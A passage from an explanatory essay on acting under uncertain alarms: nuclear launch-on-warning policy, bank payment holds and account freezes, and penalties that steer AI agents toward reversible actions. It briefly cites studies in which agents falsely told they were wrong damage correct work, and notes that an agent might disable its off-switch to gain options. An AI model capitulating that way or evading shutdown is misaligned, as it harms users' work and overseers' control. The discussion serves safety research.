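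Falcone and colleagues propose an American alternative called "decide under attack", which they credit to the retired admiral James Winnefeld. After a warning, the president could order all or part of the nuclear forces to carry out a delayed strike. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the strike. If the president died or communications failed after a real attack, the forces would still carry out the strike.

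If two sensors agree and the probability of an attack is 11%, as in the earlier example, an immediate launch has an 89% chance of being a mistake. If the president gives a delayed order instead, and one cancellation in 1,000 fails to get through, the chance of a mistaken launch falls to about 0.09%. Waiting without giving any order would avoid even this risk, so the delayed order is worthwhile only if an attack might otherwise leave nobody able to order retaliation.

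The delayed order also makes silence mean "fire", the opposite of a rule that requires permission. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy might make several warning systems show a false attack, then cut communications to block the cancellation. They reply that if there has been no attack, other ways of sending the cancellation should still work. The delayed order would therefore be safest if it took effect only after the forces had confirmed nuclear explosions for themselves. An opponent might notice some of the preparations, but one that expected a delayed response would have less reason to attack in the hope of confusing the president.

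### The deterrence case against delay

A policy of waiting may invite an attack if an enemy thinks it could destroy the victim's ability to respond. Marsh described how Soviet submarines might strike Washington, NORAD and SAC first. Even temporary paralysis could allow land-based missiles to arrive before American forces recovered. According to Falcone and colleagues, the United States adopted launch under attack in 1979 because it feared a surprise attack would destroy its land-based missiles and command posts.

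Some Russian analysts still favour launch on warning because they doubt that enough Russian forces would survive an American first strike. China has a similar problem with a smaller arsenal of about 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The case for waiting is therefore strongest for countries with many weapons that an enemy cannot find. A country without such weapons could lose most of its ability to retaliate, so its *M* is larger. It also has the most to gain from making its forces harder to destroy. An opponent that threatens those forces gives the country a reason to launch sooner, which raises the opponent's own risk of being attacked by mistake.

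Deterrence depends on what the enemy believes, so a government could keep the option to launch early while privately planning to wait. Barrett and colleagues think planners may deliberately encourage uncertainty about their policies. Falcone and colleagues object that having the option pressures a president to use it, because declining to launch is also a decision with consequences. That pressure would probably be weaker for a president who had decided beforehand to wait, but no policy can ensure that every president will make that decision.

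### Two sensors as a rule

The 2011 US instruction that Hayes analysed requires strategic warning to be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous". Dual phenomenology is central to this requirement. The instruction rates how well infrared sensors and radar each cover the areas from which missiles might come. Theatre warning follows the looser rule described earlier, which accepts more false reports in return for speed.

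The strategic and theatre systems share satellites and some ground equipment, so a fault in one can affect the other. They also have to handle many real launches. Hayes cites 6 to 20 missiles during an uneventful shift at one US warning base, and notes that hundreds may be launched in a day during a war. The frequency of launches is a poor indicator of how often the United States is attacked.

One of the theatre system's safeguards is a very short hold. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. This saves a little time when missiles may be about to land, but it removes a guard against accidental releases, which tired or frightened operators may make more often.

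Hayes doubts that real warning information can be as unambiguous as the instruction requires, and calls plans that assume it can be misleading "if not delusional". The instruction may no longer be in force, but its requirement is still a useful standard for irreversible action, provided that leaders have a safe way to respond to ambiguous alarms.

Russian procedures handle the loss of a sensor differently. According to a source quoted by Barrett and colleagues, the system can report a missile attack on radar evidence alone, but may then apply stricter criteria and track the target for longer. The extra tracking time allows a better look with the same sensor, but it cannot expose a fault in the radar itself.

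China now has both large radars and infrared satellites, so it could require the two to agree. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably does not. Chinese military writing prioritizes a fast response, and one official received praise for removing security measures that slowed command. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical publications on AI found that the main concern was missed events. Existing research on false alarms mostly offers technical solutions, such as better filtering of infrared data.

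Richter and Tom's main concern is *data fusion*, which combines readings from several sensors into one assessment. Fusion can be more accurate than requiring two separate alarms because it can use weak evidence from every sensor, and it can keep working if one sensor fails. But an officer who sees only "attack, 99%" may not know whether the radar also detected an attack, or whether it detected nothing and was outweighed by a very strong satellite signal. If the software has overestimated the satellite's reliability, requiring two separate alarms would prevent the mistake, while fusion might hide it.

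The evidence about China is indirect. Richter and Tom rely largely on published research, and say that such a secret system is hard to assess with high confidence. They would think a two-sensor rule more likely if fused verdicts were only advisory, if separate programs assessed each type of sensor, or if leaders talked more about false alarms. They also think China is unlikely to retaliate automatically, and note that President Xi has endorsed human control of nuclear decisions.

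### What AI changes

AI's clearest use in missile warning is to sort data faster than people can. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses speed, shape and altitude to classify objects as likely missiles or not. In 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data. AI might also compare a launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor.

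In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a US general, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but considered indirect use all but certain. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* reported that AI was already supporting intelligence analysis, targeting and other work that could influence nuclear decisions. A leader might therefore rely on an AI's judgement without knowing it. Shanahan recommends that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

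Political commitments mostly concern the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control that decision, but the agreement is not binding. The United States, Britain and France made a broader pledge in 2022 to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions, though it does not mention AI. The US State Department considered similar wording for an international declaration on military AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

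At a summit in November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders said that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to discuss nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Whether AI gives leaders more time depends on how they use its speed. According to Stanciuc, two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could let the United States cut its decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This is a rival's estimate of what might be possible. A faster decision process need not mean a faster launch, because the incoming missiles' flight time stays the same. If AI completed a 15-minute assessment in 90 seconds, leaders could spend the other 13.5 minutes checking it.

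Leaders can lose the benefit of faster AI analysis by deciding sooner. Suppose AI halves the average time needed to explain a false alarm, from 3.5 minutes to 1.75. By the formula Barrett and colleagues use, if leaders still take all 3.25 minutes available for an apparent submarine attack on the United States, the share of false alarms left unexplained falls from 40% to 16%. If they decide after 90 seconds, the share is 42%.

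US Strategic Command's stated aim is to use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. For a nuclear alarm, it would be safer to speed up the checks without shortening the time to decide. The checks must also be real, and Falcone and colleagues warn that modern systems may hide raw sensor data from operators, who may then trust the software because it is right every time it reports no attack. As with the classifier that called every case harmless, that record is almost no evidence of how well the software would judge an alarm.

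AI may affect decision time most by making nuclear forces easier to find. Chinese researchers fear it will help the United States locate and strike China's missiles, and Shanahan warns of the same risk to mobile launchers and submarines generally. A country that expects to lose those weapons in a first strike has a stronger reason to launch before the warheads arrive, even if AI has also improved its warning system.

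## Holding payments and freezing accounts on suspicion of fraud

A bank that suspects fraud usually has more time than a commander facing a missile alarm. The money stays in the account until the bank releases it, so a few hours' delay rarely makes a real fraud worse. Most of the harm from delay falls on customers making legitimate payments, and it grows with the length of the hold and the share of their money held.

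### From a score to a response

When a customer orders a payment, a fraud model compares it with past payments that turned out to be fraudulent or genuine. Typical inputs are the amount, the time of day, the device, whether the customer has paid this person before, and what the bank knows about the receiving account. The model produces a score, often a probability of fraud, and the bank's rules assign a response to each range of scores.

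The table runs from the response that is easiest to undo to the one that is hardest.

| Response | How the bank undoes it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the customer | Nothing to undo | A habit of ignoring warnings |
| Ask for confirmation | The customer confirms | A few lost minutes |
| Delay the payment | Releases it | A late fee or a missed deadline |
| Block the payment | Lets the customer send it again | A purchase that fell through |
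| Freeze the account | Lifts the freeze | Missed rent, bills or wages |
| Close the account | Opens a new one | Weeks of rearranging payments, and perhaps trouble finding another bank |
| Approve a payment that is fraudulent | Asks the receiving bank to return the money | The loss of whatever the thief has already moved |

Approving a fraudulent payment is often irreversible. The Singapore Police Force's *Infographic for ASCB 2025* reports that the force's Anti-Scam Command recovered over S$140.5 million of scam losses. That equals about 15% of the S$913.1 million that victims lost in 2025, a total reported in The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026).

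Asking for confirmation works well against a thief who has stolen a password, because the real customer can say they never ordered the payment. It works much less well against *authorised push payment fraud*, in which a scammer tricks the customer into sending the money. The customer is using their own phone and password, and wants the payment to go through.

Suppose a payment has a 1.5% chance of being fraudulent, and customers confirm 98% of genuine payments when the bank asks. If the suspected fraud is a thief using the account, and customers mistakenly confirm only 5% of thieves' payments, a confirmation lowers the chance of fraud to less than 0.1%. But if the suspected fraud is a scam that tricks customers into paying, and 80% of victims confirm, the chance falls only to about 1.2%. For suspected scams, the bank needs evidence from someone the scammer has not deceived, such as the receiving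 bank or the police.

### How many fraud alarms are true

Singapore's police recorded 37,308 scam cases in 2025. To convert that into a rate per payment, suppose people in Singapore make two billion transfers a year and each scam case involves one of them. About one transfer in 54,000 would then be fraudulent. Suppose also that a model detects 80% of the fraudulent transfers and wrongly flags one genuine transfer in 1,000.

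The model would raise about 30,000 true alarms and two million false ones, so about 1.5% of its alarms would be true. If it wrongly flagged only one genuine transfer in 10,000, 13% would be true. A case can involve several transfers, and many victims never report a scam, so the real share of fraudulent transfers could be higher.

A hold can be worthwhile even at 1.5%. The average loss per case was about S$24,500, and there would be 67 false alarms for each true one. If holding the money always prevented the loss, holds would do more good than harm as long as the delay cost genuine customers less than about S$365 on average. If half the victims found another way to pay the scammer, the limit would be about S$180.

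A few hours' delay would usually do far less harm than that, but a two-week freeze on someone's only account could easily do more. So the same score may justify delaying one payment but not freezing an account, and a bank that freezes accounts needs either a much better model or evidence beyond the model's score.

### Who may impose a hold, and for how long

In Britain, the customer's own bank can delay a payment under HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), which came into force on 30 October 2024. They cover sterling payments within the UK that the customer has authorised, but not payments initiated by or through the recipient, as many card payments are.

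The bank has until the end of the business day after it receives an order to establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. If it does, it can delay the payment until the end of the fourth business day after receipt, but only to contact the customer or another relevant party and find out whether to pay. An order received on a Friday could therefore wait until the following Thursday night.

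The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates British banks. Its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains what evidence a bank needs to hold a payment on suspicion of fraud. Reasonable grounds for suspicion must have "an objective factual foundation" and be more than speculation. An unusual payment is only a reason to enquire further, since many honest customers make unusual payments. Banks can take a model's assessment into account. The guidance gives no minimum probability, but an alarm with a 1.5% chance of being true seems to need other supporting evidence.

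The bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and anything the customer needs to do by the end of the next business day. It must release the payment as soon as it establishes that it should, without waiting for the fourth day. Some firms asked the FCA what to do if they still had only their original suspicion when the permitted delay ended. The FCA replied that a delay does not change the terms on which a bank can refuse a payment. The bank therefore has to decide under its ordinary rules, and can't hold the payment longer just because it is still unsure.

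American brokerage firms can hold money for much longer, but so far only to protect certain customers. *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* is a rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator. It covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. The firm can hold a withdrawal or a securities trade if it reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting such a customer, or will try to.

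The rule demands more support for a hold as the hold gets longer:

- the firm's reasonable belief is enough for the first 15 business days;
- the firm can add 10 business days if its internal review supports that belief;
- it can add another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state regulator, another competent agency or a court.

A hold can normally last up to 55 business days, or about 11 weeks, but a regulator, agency or court can end it sooner or extend it. The firm must begin its review immediately. Within two business days it must notify everyone authorised to trade on the account and any *trusted contact*, a person the firm may contact about the account. A trusted contact can provide independent evidence. But relatives and carers can be exploiters too, so the firm does not have to notify anyone it reasonably suspects.

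FINRA wants to extend these powers. In August 2026, it asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to approve a new rule that would let firms delay transactions by customers of any age for up to 10 business days if they reasonably believe fraud is involved. It also proposed longer holds under Rule 2165 in limited cases where government authorities need more time. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02*, an earlier consultation, had suggested a maximum of 145 business days, almost seven months. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page lists no decision on the proposals between 15 October and 23 November 2026.

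InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* quotes a warning against "forcing investors who have done everything right to endure months-long freezes". The concern is reasonable, because a longer limit also puts less pressure on investigators to finish. It would be less serious if each extension required new evidence, not just an unfinished investigation.

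Singapore's Protection from Scams Act took effect on 1 July 2025 and is aimed at people who refuse to believe they are being scammed, according to SingaporeLegalAdvice. Under the Act, the police can issue a restriction order to banks if they consider it necessary to protect someone who is likely to send money to a scammer, or to withdraw cash or borrow for one. *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (The Star, 2025) reports that the police consider whether the person has already paid the scammer and is still in contact.

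These orders are far broader than a delay to one payment. When the government introduced the bill, The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024) listed transfers, cash machines, credit and bank counter transactions among the services an order would restrict. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that an order lasts up to 30 days and that the police can renew it up to five times, for a total of about six months. The person can still withdraw money for living expenses.

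The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would give more responsibility to the bank that receives the money. It was not yet law at the start of November 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, had adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October, but the European Parliament still had to hold its second reading (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Even if it entered into force in January 2027, banks would not have to comply until about October 2028.

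Accounts of the new power differ on whether a bank must use it. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a summary of the political agreement, the receiving bank will have to freeze any transaction it finds suspicious. Finologee, which sells compliance software, describes two levels of intervention, and at the first, a bank with "objectively justified reasons to suspect" fraud may choose to withhold the money and return it to the sender's bank. A duty to freeze would probably produce more false alarms than a choice, because a bank could break the law by releasing a payment too readily.

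| Rule | Who imposes the hold | Evidence | Longest hold | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2024 | The payer's bank | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone else | End of the fourth business day after the order | The bank pays or refuses |
| US, Rule 2165 | A brokerage firm | Reasonable belief that someone is exploiting an older or impaired customer | 55 business days, unless an authority extends it | The firm releases it, time runs out, or an authority ends it |
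| Singapore, 2025 | The police | The person is likely to give money to a scammer | 30 days, with up to five renewals | The police lift it or it expires |
| EU, not yet law | The payee's bank | Objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud | Not yet in force | The bank makes the money available or returns it |

### How much money delay saves

Unlike a second look at a radar, a hold on a payment may prevent the fraud as well as help the bank identify it, because it gives the victim time to talk to someone outside the scam. Under the British regulator's guidance, a bank can also use the delay to try to talk the customer out of paying.

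Stopping a payment does not always save the money, because the customer may trust the scammer more than the bank. Firms told the FCA that a customer whose bank refuses a payment may send it through another provider. Singapore's police counted at least 131 cases in 2025 in which victims handed over gold bars, which are harder to trace than transfers.

The effect of holds is hard to isolate in official figures. Singapore's police sent over 32,800 text alerts to more than 26,000 victims in 2025, and associated them with more than S$267.5 million of potential losses. That is about S$10,000 per victim, but both amounts depend on a guess about what the victims would have sent without the alerts. The alerts also left the decision to the victim, so their success would be evidence for warnings rather than freezes.

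Scam cases in Singapore fell from more than 50,000 in 2024 to 37,308 in 2025. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 cases fell by a further 14.4%, losses by 17.9%, and cases with losses of at least S$100,000 by 24.5%. Over the same period, the authorities ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation scams, disrupted scam websites and restricted services for people who help scammers move money, which may also have contributed to these falls.

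Restriction orders can explain very little of the fall. The police had issued only 12 by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). At the previous year's rate of scams, that is roughly one order for every 2,000 cases. The orders may still matter a great deal to the people concerned. The Standard mentions a 64-year-old woman who gave S$400,000 to a supposed lover, and a six-month freeze might well have left her better off.

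The police lifted one of the 12 orders because they no longer thought the person was at risk. Two others ended because they had reached the limit of five renewals, which doesn't show that the danger had passed. The other nine were still in effect. To learn whether the orders work, the police would have to find out how many people paid the scammer afterwards.

### Reversible for the bank, permanent for the customer

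A bank can lift a freeze with one command, and its own records will then look as they did before, but the customer may still be worse off. Suppose a customer's rent is due on the 1st, and the bank freezes the account on the 28th and lifts the freeze two weeks later. By then the customer may have paid a late fee, borrowed at high interest or received an eviction notice, and lifting the freeze undoes none of these.

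If the account belongs to a small employer, the staff may go unpaid although nobody suspected them of anything. Delaying payments made through third-party apps can also harm sellers and buyers. Firms told the British regulator that a merchant might assume a delayed payment had failed and keep the goods, only for the money to arrive days later.

Wells Fargo mistakenly froze more than a million accounts. Holding only the suspicious deposits would have left customers the rest of their money for rent and food. The British rule on delays has this advantage because it applies to a single payment.

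Complaints such as Miss R's, about her delayed house payment, are weak evidence of how common wrongful holds are. An ombudsman can judge whether a bank treated one customer fairly but can't count the other customers whose payments it wrongly delayed, because many of them never complain.

Compensation covers only part of the harm. Under the British rule, the bank must pay any charges and interest that the delay causes, whether or not it makes the payment. According to the FCA, this includes another company's late-payment charge but not wider losses, such as a missed investment. Under this provision, a customer who lost the house because of a delay could therefore recover a £30 late fee but not the losses from losing the house.

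Britain's requirement that banks reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud, introduced in the same month as the new power to delay payments, gives banks an incentive to delay too often. Suppose a bank would have to refund a £10,000 scam in full, and a mistaken hold costs it £20 in staff time and late fees. If it counts only its own losses, it should hold the payment whenever the chance of fraud is above 20/10,020, or 0.2%. If a mistaken hold also does £500 of harm to the customer, counting everyone's losses raises the threshold to 520/10,520, or about 5%. When the chance of fraud is between those two figures, holding the payment benefits the bank but does more harm than good overall.

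The FCA tries to correct this through the *Consumer Duty*, its general requirement that firms deliver good outcomes for customers. Firms must avoid foreseeable harm without creating "unreasonable barriers", and will probably need staff customers can reach in real time. Making banks pay a modest fixed sum for each mistaken delay would create a more direct incentive, but it might make them too slow to stop real scams.

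Singapore reduces the harm of a freeze by letting people apply to the police to withdraw money. Ten of the 12 people under restriction orders asked to withdraw money for daily expenses, and the police approved every request. Reviewing individual requests may work for a dozen people, but a bank could not do it for a million frozen accounts. A member of parliament, Kenneth Tiong, asked about restrictions that would leave automatic bill payments running or only limit the size of transfers. The minister, K Shanmugam, replied that banks would have to change their systems significantly, and that the government had decided not to prioritise this for now.

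Allowing existing bill payments would make a long freeze far less damaging and add little risk. A landlord whom the customer has paid every month for three years, for example, is unlikely to be a scammer. Changing the software would be expensive, but banks could use the new version for their own freezes as well as for the few that the police order.

### Why blocked payments hide a model's mistakes

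Banks need to know how often their alarms are false, and blocking a payment makes this hard to find out. When a bank approves a fraudulent payment, the victim usually notices and reports it. The report gives the payment a *label*, a record of whether it was fraudulent, which the bank can use to test and retrain its model. When the bank blocks a payment, no money moves and nobody reports a loss. A genuine customer may complain, but may also give up or pay another way, and a scam victim who still trusts the scammer may complain just as strongly.

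Suppose a bank examines a million payments in a month, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its model blocks 1,000 payments, 150 of them fraudulent and 850 genuine. The other 50 frauds go through, and the victims report them.

If the bank counts every blocked payment as fraud, it will conclude that it stopped 1,000 frauds out of 1,050, or 95%. In fact it stopped 150 out of 200, or 75%, and 850 of its 1,000 blocks, or 85%, were mistakes. The next model, if trained on these labels, would learn that customers like those 850 are fraudsters. It might then block more of them, and the bank's figures would appear to improve.

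Leaving the blocked payments out of the training data causes a different problem. The next model would learn from only the 50 frauds that the old model missed. Its training data would include none of the kinds of fraud that the old model reliably caught, so it might start letting them through.

Ordinary calibration tests have the same gap. They can show whether payments with a 1% score are fraudulent 1% of the time, because the bank approves most of them and learns the outcome. But the bank has few outcomes to check for scores high enough to trigger a block.

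### Finding out which alarms were false

Banks can learn more from delaying payments than from blocking them, because a payment released after checking can still be labelled genuine or fraudulent. The FCA tells banks to record the grounds for each delay, its length, the value of the payment, whether they completed or refused it, and whether they identified the customer as vulnerable. The decision to complete or refuse a payment does not establish whether it was fraudulent, but a bank could match the completed payments with fraud reports from the following months. Because those payments passed the bank's checks, it would learn little from them about the refused ones.

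Some firms wanted the FCA to collect figures on correct and mistaken delays. It planned to start with its existing supervision, find out what data firms hold, and then consult on permanent reporting. Banks' totals would be comparable only if they all used the same criteria for a mistaken delay.

A bank can estimate its mistakes most directly by releasing a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise block. If the bank in the example released 5% of them, it would let through 50 a month, of which about seven or eight would be fraudulent. After one month, it would estimate that 15% of blocked payments were fraudulent, give or take about 10 percentage points. After a year and 600 releases, the margin would be about three points. At an average loss of £2,000, the released frauds would cost about £15,000 a month, and about 42 genuine customers would avoid a mistaken block.

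The bank can reduce the losses by releasing a smaller share of the most suspicious payments, provided it weights the results to correct for this. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 blocked payments have moderate scores and 100 have very high ones. The bank releases one in ten of the first group and finds 9 frauds among 90 payments. It releases one in 20 of the second and finds 3 among 5. Each released payment represents ten blocked payments in the first group and 20 in the second, so the estimate is 9 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 150 frauds, or 15%. Pooling the released payments without weighting them would give 12 frauds out of 95, or only 12.6%. Because so few payments from the second group are released, the bank would need many months of data before relying on the result.

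The serious objection is that the bank would knowingly let some customers send money to criminals. It should at least refund them in full, limit the amounts, and exclude payments to accounts it already knows criminals use. A refund may not undo all the harm, since a successful payment can strengthen a victim's trust in a scammer who then asks for more. Each exclusion also leaves a group of payments for which the bank can't see its errors. The problem resembles Charlier's example of genetically modified organisms, where people can find the answer only by taking an irreversible step.

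The law may limit such tests too. Delays under the British rule and holds under FINRA's are both optional, so neither rule by itself forbids releasing payments at random. Banks must still obey money-laundering law, and a European duty to freeze every suspicious transaction would leave the receiving bank little room to release any.

Banks can label some blocked payments without releasing them. If several customers report the same receiving account, a blocked payment to that account was probably fraudulent too. Investigators can also examine a random sample of blocked payments in depth, preferably without seeing the model's score, which might bias them. These labels are less certain than real outcomes, but no customer has to lose money to produce them.

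A bank could also pick half of its borderline payments at random to get a warning and delay the other half by a day, then compare how much money each group of customers lost to fraud and how many genuine payments arrived late. This would measure the effect of a delay compared with a warning, which is impossible using Singapore's national totals. To count money that victims sent another way, the bank would also have to follow up with customers in both groups.

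## Building a preference for reversible actions into AI systems

A bank can decide in advance which fraud scores lead to a delay and which to a freeze. But an *AI agent*, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, chooses many of its own steps. Its designers can limit its actions, train it to avoid steps it can't undo, or tell it to be careful.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that agents need a preference for reversible actions more than chatbots do. A chatbot can correct a wrong answer in its next message, but an agent can't undo a mistaken deletion or payment by writing another message, and its later steps may build on the mistake.

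### Limits on what the system may do

Designers can let an alarm classifier start a hold by itself, but require approval from a separate authority and evidence from a source other than the classifier before any irreversible action. A false alarm alone can then trigger only a hold, however confident the classifier is. This works even if the model has no preference for reversible actions.

Someone has to decide which actions count as reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes sorting agents' actions into reversibility classes. *POLAR* (2026) describes fixed rules that score each tool call between 0 and 1, where *w* is a weight set in advance:

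- *w* if another action reverses it;
- *w* if the agent can reverse it within some limit that still holds, and 0 if the limit has passed;
- *w* × (1 − loss) if the agent can only compensate for it;
- 0 if it uses something up for good or has effects outside the system.

Suppose an agent cancels a hotel booking, *w* is 1, and the rules count the rebooking fee as a loss of 0.2. The cancellation scores 0.8, while an email telling the guest not to come scores 0. Because no language model makes the judgement, the same call in the same circumstances always gets the same score. But the rules cover only the effects someone thought to list. Delaying a house payment would probably count as fully reversible, although the buyer might lose the house.

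*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested a gate of this kind. Agents that had done a task correctly were falsely told their work was wrong, and they often damaged it while trying to fix it. The gate blocked deletions and reversals until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. In tests with two models, it reduced this damage by about 72%. A written rule demanding new evidence worked almost as well and got more agents to reject the accusation. The gate prevented most of the damage even though more agents accepted the accusation. Its weak point is the second confirmation, because a mistaken user can easily confirm the same mistake.

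Holds also need limits, because they can do a lot of harm on their own, as the filter that froze more than a million Wells Fargo accounts did. A designer could, for example, let a classifier delay up to 1,000 payments a day and require a person to approve any further holds. The designer also has to choose what happens when a hold expires, because one of the irreversible outcomes may then follow automatically.

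An AI system that can't take an action itself can still influence people to take it. In the 2026 ship incident, the chatbot couldn't board a ship, but people prepared to act on its mistake.

### Penalties for closing off options

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. If designers reward it only for reaching a goal, it has no reason to avoid breaking things on the way. Starting in 2018, researchers experimented with subtracting a penalty for side effects from this reward, mostly in tiny simulated worlds such as grids with one or two objects.

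Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalize an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing:

penalty = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*s*</sub> max(*R*(idle, *s*) − *R*(now, *s*), 0).

*N* is the number of possible states. *R*(now, *s*) measures how easily the agent can reach state *s* from the present situation, from 0 (impossible) to 1. *R*(idle, *s*) measures how easily it could reach *s* from the situation that inaction would have produced. The agent's reward falls by *β* times the penalty, where *β* sets how cautious the agent should be.

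In one of their grids, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. Suppose the grid has 20 possible states, and that pushing the box into the corner makes 15 of them unreachable, while pushing it sideways makes only two unreachable. The penalties are 0.75 and 0.1. Multiplied by a *β* of 10, they differ by 6.5 points, far more than the point or two saved by the shorter route. In the experiment, agents without a penalty took the shortest route, and agents with this penalty took the safer one. A cruder penalty, which measured only whether the agent could restore the baseline state, failed because either push made that impossible.

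Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed *attainable utility preservation*. It measures what an action does to the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals:

penalty = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*Q<sub>i</sub>*(action) − *Q<sub>i</sub>*(nothing)|.

*Q<sub>i</sub>* is the most reward the agent could expect to earn on goal *i* after taking the action, or after doing nothing for one step. The penalty is the total difference between these two values across all the goals. The method divides the penalty by the sum of the *Q<sub>i</sub>*(nothing), multiplies it by a caution setting *λ*, and subtracts the result from the reward. Suppose a factory robot could earn 10 on each of two other goals, making widgets and keeping the floor clean. If a shortcut would break the widget machine and cut the first figure to 2, the penalty is 8, or 0.4 after dividing by 20. With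 *λ* at its default of 0.67, the shortcut has to earn about 0.27 more than a careful route to be worth taking.

Turner and colleagues generated the other goals at random, and five were enough to produce careful behaviour in their grids. This probably worked because a broken machine or a trapped box makes many goals harder to achieve. The full method got the best outcome in all five of their test worlds, while relative reachability did so in three. They attributed the difference mainly to details of the penalty that relative reachability could adopt. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a version of one of these, the comparison with a single step of inaction, in a revised paper.

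Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimated reversibility from experience. They define an action's reversibility as the highest probability, under any later behaviour, of returning to the state before it. This is hard to calculate, so they trained a classifier on an easier task. It receives two observations in random order and estimates the probability *ψ* that one came before the other. If an agent often sees green grass turn brown but never the reverse, *ψ* for that change is close to 1. The agent's reward becomes

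task reward + *f*(*ψ*),

where *f* is zero up to a threshold and negative above it. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, the agent would pay a penalty for a step onto grass with *ψ* = 0.99, but not for a step along a stone path with *ψ* = 0.5.

In a simulated grass world, an ordinary agent walked anywhere, while one penalized for hard-to-reverse actions kept to the path. In another version, the system rejected any action it estimated to be too hard to reverse and chose again. That agent spoiled no grass during training, although it learned more slowly. The classifier that estimated reversibility had first learned from the recorded steps of an agent moving at random, which does no real harm in a simulation. Nobody can collect that kind of experience of nuclear war, so a simulator would have to supply it.

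Later researchers have addressed some of the weaknesses. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a learned reversibility classifier to detect when an agent may be stuck and need human help. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method of Grinsztajn and colleagues for using one threshold everywhere and looking only a short time ahead. It also adds an explicit way to roll back bad steps.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents, replacing the other goals with scores from several weaker models that review each proposed action. The system becomes more cautious after a harmful outcome and less cautious after safe ones. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this method is less well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A system that learns caution from its failures would learn it only after the catastrophe,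 and a long run of safe outcomes beforehand would make it less careful.

### When doing nothing does the damage

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both compare an action with doing nothing, so they work best when doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car on a winding road. If the agent driving does nothing, the car crashes. The agent would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

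This problem is more serious for an agent that checks payments. If doing nothing lets a payment through, the agent receives no penalty when a thief empties the account. Overman and Bayati's guarantee likewise assumes that the default action is harmless, which is false during a real attack.

The methods also differ in how they treat a hold that would save an option inaction would lose, as when a crew moves an aircraft away from its base during an attack.

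| Method | Penalty for doing nothing | Penalty for the hold |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | None | None, if it closes off nothing else |
| Attainable utility preservation | None | Yes, because the agent can now achieve more than if it had done nothing |
| Reversibility-aware learning | Yes, if the damage comes soon enough | None, if the agent can return to the earlier state |

Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in what an agent can achieve, as well as losses. Disabling its off-switch lets an agent achieve more, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. But penalizing gains also discourages an agent from saving options that are about to disappear. Relative reachability, in the version shown here, permits the hold but gives the agent no reason to choose it, so the task reward has to provide one.

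Reversibility-aware learning does not compare actions with doing nothing, and it has a different problem. If every available action leads to some permanent loss, the version that rejects irreversible actions has no action left to choose.

A false alarm can also weaken the relative reachability penalty. Suppose firing a country's missiles uses them up, and a real attack would destroy them on the ground. If the agent puts the probability of an attack at *p*, it expects the missiles to survive inaction with probability 1 − *p*, and the penalty for using them up shrinks by the same factor. At *p* = 0.1, the penalty is 90% of its peacetime size, and at *p* = 0.99 it is 1%. The agent would still be penalized for the destruction the missiles cause, but an overconfident classifier would remove part of its restraint during a false alarm.

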